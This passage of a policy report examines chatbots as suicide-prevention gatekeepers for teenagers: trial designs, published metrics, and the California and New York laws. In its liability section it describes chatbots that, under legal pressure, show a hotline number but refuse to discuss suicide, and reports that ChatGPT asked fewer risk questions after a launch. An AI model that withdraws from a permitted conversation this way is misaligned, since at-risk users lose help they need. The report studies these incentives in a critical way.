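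A chatbot platform can avoid most of this by assigning individual accounts. Following seven million teenage users for one year would provide enough person-years to compare deaths. That is about half the number of US teenagers who have used a chatbot, so a very large platform might manage it in a year or two and a smaller one in several, but no school trial could. Friends who compare their chatbots may blur the difference between groups, but probably not by much.

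### Releasing a feature region by region

Individual assignment doesn't suit features that reach whole communities, such as a national campaign to get parents to link accounts. A company could release such a feature in stages and choose the order by lottery. It might divide a country into 40 regions and add 8 every six months. During the first six months, 8 regions would have the feature and 32 would not, and after two years all 40 would have it.

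Researchers would compare regions with and without the feature on the same date. This removes the effects of school holidays, news coverage and national trends, which would distort a before-and-after comparison. The company would have to release other updates everywhere at once, or researchers could not tell the effects of those updates from the effects of the feature.

Wyman and colleagues recommend a similar design for Sources of Strength. Researchers can use existing official death records instead of collecting new mortality data. Organisers can also correct problems in the early regions before the next ones start. If a chatbot company changes its chatbot between stages, it should analyse the early and late versions separately as well as together.

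Regions are also clusters, and they are so large that even a tiny *ρ* matters. If regions' death rates typically vary by 30% around 10 per 100,000, *ρ* is only 0.000009. But with 100,000 teenagers in each region, the design effect is about 1.9. Comparing each region with its own past removes some of that variation. Regional death counts also include teenagers who never use the chatbot, which dilutes any effect further.

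### Why alerted and unalerted teenagers are not comparable

If a company already sends alerts, comparing the teenagers whose parents received one with those whose parents did not would be badly misleading, because alerts go to the teenagers who seem to be in the most danger.

Suppose software flags 10,000 teenagers, and reviewers alert the parents of the 2,000 who worry them most. Without an alert, 10% of those 2,000 would attempt suicide, and alerts reduce this to 8%. Of the other 8,000, 2% attempt suicide. The alerts prevent 40 attempts, but the alerted teenagers still have four times the attempt rate of the others, so an analyst who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that alerts are dangerous.

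Bias can also make alerts look more effective than they are. Parents who link accounts may be more attentive, in which case their children would do better even if the alerts did nothing. And if a teenager attempts suicide while reviewers are still reading the conversation, the analyst may count the attempt in the group without alerts.

If random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare teenagers whose scores fell just above the threshold for human review with those just below it. The groups should be nearly identical except that reviewers considered alerts only for the first group. The comparison gives a fair estimate of the effect of human review for borderline cases, but not for the teenagers in greatest danger.

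### Consent, control groups and stopping rules

Trials with minors usually require a parent's consent and the young person's own agreement, and SEYLE obtained both. Asking parents first in a chatbot trial would exclude many of the teenagers most important to study, since some confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. Wyman and his colleagues instead let parents opt their children out of the surveys. An ethics board might accept a similar opt-out, or the teenager's agreement alone, for a trial comparing two ways of suggesting a crisis line. Parental alerts can cause serious harm at home, so both the parent and the teenager should agree to them when linking their accounts.

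A follow-up notification that mentions a suicide study could appear on a teenager's locked phone, where family members might see it. The message should look neutral, and the teenager should be able to choose how and when to receive it.

Nobody in the control group should get less help than the existing product provides. Every group should get crisis resources, direct questions about suicide and the same response to immediate danger, as SEYLE had one emergency procedure for all its schools. Researchers can randomise choices whose benefit is uncertain, such as whether to alert parents in borderline cases or which adult to suggest first. They should not withhold an established alert when a teenager may attempt suicide that night.

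An independent committee should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial. It should write down its stopping rules before the trial starts, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If the committee checked five times at the usual 5% threshold, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference where none existed. It should therefore require much stronger evidence to declare success early.

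The standard for pausing because of harm should be lower. Suppose there were 20 attempts among users of the new design and 10 among users of the old one, in groups of equal size. A split at least that uneven against the new design would happen by chance about 5% of the time. That doesn't prove harm, but it justifies pausing enrolment and reviewing the cases. The committee should also review every death individually, since there will be too few for statistics to give a timely warning.

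Besides attempts and deaths, the committee should count police visits, involuntary examinations and reports of violence after an alert, as well as teenagers who unlink their accounts or stop mentioning suicide. It should also look at younger teenagers separately, because Sources of Strength may have harmed ninth graders in one trial.

### Linked records and access for outsiders

To learn which users were treated for a suicide attempt or died, researchers have to match accounts with health and death records. The company should not receive those records, and the health authorities do not need the chats, so a trusted third party could take names and dates of birth from both sides, match them and replace them with codes. Researchers would analyse the coded file on a secure computer and publish only totals too large to identify anyone.

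Matching will miss some deaths because many teenagers use nicknames or false birth dates. If it finds only 70% of deaths in each group, the trial needs about 5 million person-years per group instead of 3.5 million. It would be worse if one group had better records than the other, for example because linking a parent's account also confirms the teenager's name. The company should therefore collect the details used for matching before it assigns anyone to a group.

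Independent researchers also need access to the conversations, including unflagged ones. At a March 2026 workshop attended by AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal, participants broadly agreed that companies should not just grade their own systems by their own standards. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants also wanted a neutral body to hold sensitive conversations for research. Researchers could then choose their own samples instead of relying on a company's selection. They should register their main outcome in advance and be free to publish without the company's approval.

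### What a company should publish

A company should publish the following figures at least twice a year and after every major update. It should give the number of cases behind each percentage and break down the results by age group and language where there are enough cases.

- **Coverage:** how many teenage accounts it has, what share are linked to an adult, and how often it mistakes a teenager for an adult.
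- **Detection:** sensitivity and specificity, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and an estimate of missed cases that includes a random sample of unflagged conversations.
- **Asking:** how often the chatbot asks directly about suicide when there are signs of risk.
- **Referral:** how often it names a specific service, how often a person answers a direct handoff, and how many teenagers report reaching any human helper within a week.
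- **Alerts:** how many it sends, how many adults open them, and the time from the first serious message to delivery, for both the typical alert and the slowest 5%.
- **Harm:** complaints, police visits, violence at home and other serious events after an alert, with an explanation of how the company looked for them.
- **Trials:** the results of every randomised comparison, including those that found no benefit.

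A company could easily make its chatbot look good by publishing only some of these measures. It can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer teenagers, shorten its average delay by dropping difficult cases, and increase referrals by repeating a hotline number, even if nobody calls it.

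## Who should carry the duty: law and the positions taken

In December 2026, a company that runs a companion chatbot in California or New York must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must refer those users to a crisis service. Neither state requires it to tell a parent or anyone else. California will require more in July 2027, but a company that sees an imminent threat to a minor will be able to connect the minor to a crisis line instead of alerting a linked parent.

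### Four duties in California and New York

Lawmakers can require a company to keep a protocol, refer the user, notify someone else or report figures.

| Law | In force from | Protocol | Referral | Notifying someone else | Reporting figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Yes, published | Yes | No | Yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 |
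| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | No | No | No | No |
| California, SB 1119 (main duties) | July 2027 | Yes, for minors | Yes | A linked parent, unless the company connects the minor to a crisis line instead | Audit summaries, but no counts |

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first law on companion chatbots, prohibits a company from letting its chatbot talk with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers a user who expresses suicidal ideation to a service such as a hotline or text line. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

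From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued in the previous year. Naming a service is only the first step of a referral, so the count will be weak evidence of whether anyone got help.

New York's Article 47 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) requires both "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and a referral to 988 or a similar service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

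These duties apply only to products that meet the legal definition of a companion. In California, a chatbot qualifies if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) is narrower and covers only systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, sustaining a personal dialogue and asking unprompted questions about emotions. A company could therefore try to avoid New York's Article 47 by making its chatbot ask fewer of these questions. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

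### California's choice between a parent and a crisis line

California named its second law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker than that. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

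- notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child streamlined access to 988 or another crisis line.

A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of the law that would have required companies to notify a linked parent of any substantial risk to the child within 12 hours. The final law gives companies more discretion, but it also covers teenagers with no linked parent and allows for homes where an alert could be dangerous. Companies must also tell linked teenagers in advance that a parent may be notified. OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't mention warning the teenager when an alert goes out, so the company may have to add a warning.

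The law's main weakness is that the duty begins only when the company itself "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so a company that rarely reaches that conclusion rarely has to act. Independent audits could expose this, but the first are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The law requires auditors to check whether companies follow their policies, but not to estimate how many suicidal teenagers the companies miss.

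By default, a minor's session must also end after an hour, with no stated exception for a conversation about suicide. A company should make sure a teenager who reaches the limit during a crisis is already in contact with a person.

### New York's limits on asking and remembering

New York's newer law could make a chatbot a worse gatekeeper. Article 48, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers almost any chatbot that holds a conversation, apart from narrow business and technical tools. For minors, it bans outputs that promote suicide or encourage secrecy, and it also bans two features that can help a chatbot recognise risk:

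- unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- the use of information about the user's health or well-being from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago.

If a teenager writes that they want to die, asking about suicide is surely a direct response. The law is less clear about the student who asked for a goodbye message to the team, because a question about suicide goes beyond that request. The company also could not use the student's remark last week that everyone would be better off without them. California, too, turns off memory for minors by default, but its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe. New York's law has no such exception.

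When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, she presented the memory rule as a protection for sensitive information. That protection is reasonable against a chatbot that uses a teenager's sadness to keep them talking. But LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

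A court might resolve the conflict by relying on Article 47, which is still in force and requires efforts to detect suicidal ideation. The attorney general could resolve it sooner by issuing a rule that lets chatbots ask about suicide when there is a specific reason, and use earlier signs of risk when asking.

### Other states and countries

Other states have mostly copied the duties to keep a protocol and refer users. Washington and Oregon also require yearly reports on the number of referrals, and companies can refer minors to youth peer support lines (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Washington's law takes effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026) and allows either software or a person to make the referral (Mayer Brown, 2026).

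MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with AI companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Trump administration has asked it not to override state laws that protect children from chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). State law is therefore likely to remain the main source of these duties in the United States for now.

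Elsewhere, the main rules deal more with harmful content than with referral. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires services to protect children from content that promotes suicide. But it was designed for search engines and platforms where users share content, so a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content could fall outside it. In Australia, industry codes registered in 2025 require AI companion services to keep material about suicide and self-harm away from minors.

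### Should teenagers have access at all?

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer "a safe, developmentally appropriate experience". The institute set a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The institute also worries that parents will trust protections that often fail.

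This position at least gives OpenAI a standard to meet, but a ban would be hard to enforce. In the institute's own tests, ChatGPT kept treating users as adults after they said they were 13. Unless OpenAI first improves its age checks, a ban would move some teenagers to the adult version, where no parent can receive an alert. Common Sense Media does not oppose all use by teenagers. In January, it and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure that would have required age checks and parental controls (Common Sense Media, 2026).

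The Jed Foundation says companies should offer "no emotionally responsive chatbot" to anyone under 18, because simulated friendship or therapy can delay help-seeking and weaken real relationships. It says any other AI that young people use should detect distress and connect the user directly to a crisis service. The foundation also wants independent audits and a federal office for youth mental health and AI safety.

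This position is closer to the evidence on gatekeepers, since it keeps the referral and removes the product most likely to compete with friends. But "emotionally responsive" is hard to define, because a chatbot has to respond to a frightened teenager's fear to persuade them to accept help. In the foundation's own suggested message, the chatbot says it is just a machine and asks, "Who are the people in your life you can talk to?" A workable ban could cover chatbots that present themselves as friends or partners and still allow this kind of reply.

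OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would be like telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. It also says ChatGPT should not replace real relationships. OpenAI supported SB 1119 and, in its letter to the governor, praised the bill for preserving "responsible uses of memory".

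OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this position. The argument about learning also doesn't show that teenagers benefit from discussing suicide with ChatGPT. But the two uses are hard to separate, because a student who uses a chatbot for chemistry may disclose a crisis in the same window. Even a homework tool therefore needs to recognise risk and refer students to help.

The fourth position leaves open the question of access and focuses on how chatbots should respond. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit with 145 partner organisations, including AI companies. In its primer, Saltz and Leibowicz call for shared definitions, tests and best practices, and ask whether chatbots might be "gatekeeper-equivalents". They also warn that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that legal mandates may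 contradict each other or lack evidence, as the laws in California and New York illustrate.

Shared guidance could spread good practice faster than legislation and is easier to revise than twelve state laws. But the project did not initially focus on enforcement or liability, and the more detailed guidance promised in the primer had no set date. A company that ignores voluntary guidance faces no penalty unless a regulator or court adopts the guidance as a standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute is also writing its own standards with help from Crisis Text Line (*A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*), so companies may end up choosing between competing versions.

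### The case for a confidant that is always available

Some researchers see a benefit in the conversation itself. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) point out in their primer, *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, that some people may have little or no support apart from a chatbot. They quote McBain and his colleagues, who argue that a "hard stop", in which a chatbot gives only a hotline number, could be a missed opportunity. A referral also does not help someone who avoids helplines for fear of involuntary hospitalisation.

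An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) strongly criticizes OpenAI but also explores, with guidance from the suicide prevention researcher Ursula Whiteside, how ChatGPT could help suicidal patients. It argues that a safe product would need to be less flattering and less engaging, and therefore less profitable. On this view, a chatbot may be worth having as a confidant, but a company that earns more when people keep talking may not build a good one.

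Suicidal teenagers have had little say in this debate. Participants in Partnership on AI's workshop strongly agreed that people with lived experience, such as at-risk adolescents, should help design these systems. UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026) gives researchers similar advice. Teenagers could help settle practical questions, such as which wording feels dismissive and which adult they would accept as a contact.

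This gives companies a good reason to keep the conversation open while the chatbot tries to bring in another person, but it doesn't show that an always-available confidant prevents suicide attempts.

### Does hearing a disclosure create a duty to respond?

Merely carrying a message seems too weak a basis for a duty. Suicidal people confide in friends by phone, and nobody expects the phone company to listen in and intervene. In American law, a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. Such duties tend to come from a relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care that chatbots do not have.

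A chatbot company does more than carry a user's messages. Its software processes a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, may flag it as dangerous, and always replies. That reply can make the situation better or worse, so the company should be responsible for its quality. Asking about suicide and suggesting help also take very little effort, so omitting them is hard to justify.

This duty should not depend on what the company knows, because a company could then avoid it by switching off its detector. New York's Article 47 addresses this by requiring reasonable efforts to detect risk. California's duty to alert or connect has a milder form of the problem, since it depends on the company's own determination.

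A duty to notify someone needs a stronger justification. The company has to know whom to contact, be fairly sure of the danger, and have reason to think the adult is safe to tell. The law can reasonably require a company that has linked parent accounts and trained reviewers to use them. If the law required only that, companies would have little reason to create those links. SB 1119 partly addresses this by requiring companies to actively promote parental controls.

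Companies also can't carry the whole duty, because someone has to answer when a teenager accepts a referral. SB 243 and SB 1119 will probably send more people to crisis lines, but neither includes money for those lines. The Jed Foundation asks lawmakers to fund helplines for young people and their caregivers, and any state that requires referrals should fund them.

### Calling a chatbot a gatekeeper

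The word "gatekeeper" could lead a teenager or parent to think that a trained person is watching. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Common Sense Media's warning that teenagers may trust a chatbot's mental health advice because it is good at homework. Nobody has measured how much the label would add to that trust, but the risk is plausible.

Lawmakers have already restricted similar claims. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* describes a California law, AB 489, that forbids companies from implying that AI output comes from a licensed health professional. Gatekeepers don't need a licence, so calling a chatbot one might not by itself break that law. In New York, however, a chatbot that told a minor it was their gatekeeper could violate Article 48, which bars it from implying a professional relationship or a role of authority.

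The term "gatekeeper" is still useful to developers, auditors and regulators because it describes specific tasks that they can test. By that standard, a chatbot that names a hotline without asking any questions has done only part of the job. A company can use the term in its internal specifications and tell teenagers something simpler, such as that the chatbot is software, cannot see whether they are safe and will try to help them reach a person.

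### What liability rewards

Lawsuits and fines can make companies more careful, and in *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Orrick expects the new rights to sue to have this effect. They can also make companies defensive. Under SB 243, a missed referral can cost a company at least $1,000 plus legal fees, while an unneeded one costs it nothing, so the safest legal strategy is to show a hotline number at the slightest hint of risk.

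Article 48, by contrast, discourages asking users about suicide. Its maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. In the earlier example of a million teenage users, the less accurate detector flagged 11,335 of them in a week. If each question about suicide counted as a violation, asking each of them once could bring penalties of up to about $283 million. An attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company not to ask.

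Over-referral and refusal can therefore occur together. A chatbot could meet the basic duty to refer by showing a hotline number, yet decline to discuss suicide. Judd and colleagues warn that users may feel abandoned when a chatbot withdraws like this. A company can also avoid most of SB 1119's crisis duties by excluding minors, although it would still need to check users' ages.

The evidence so far does not show a simple move towards over-referral. SB 243 had been in force for more than seven months when ChatGPT for Teens launched, yet ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the launch. It also asked far fewer questions, which would fit a retreat from difficult conversations. But that change came before New York enacted Article 48, and the new model or teenage settings could explain it without any influence from lawyers.

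Lawmakers could reduce both incentives by protecting a company from liability for asking about suicide in good faith, or for continuing a conversation while it connects the user to help. In return, the company would have to meet an independent standard and publish how many users reached a person. The protection should not cover a company that ignored repeated warnings, as the Raine family alleges OpenAI did. It should also lapse if the company stops publishing its results, since families and regulators could no longer check whether the standard works.
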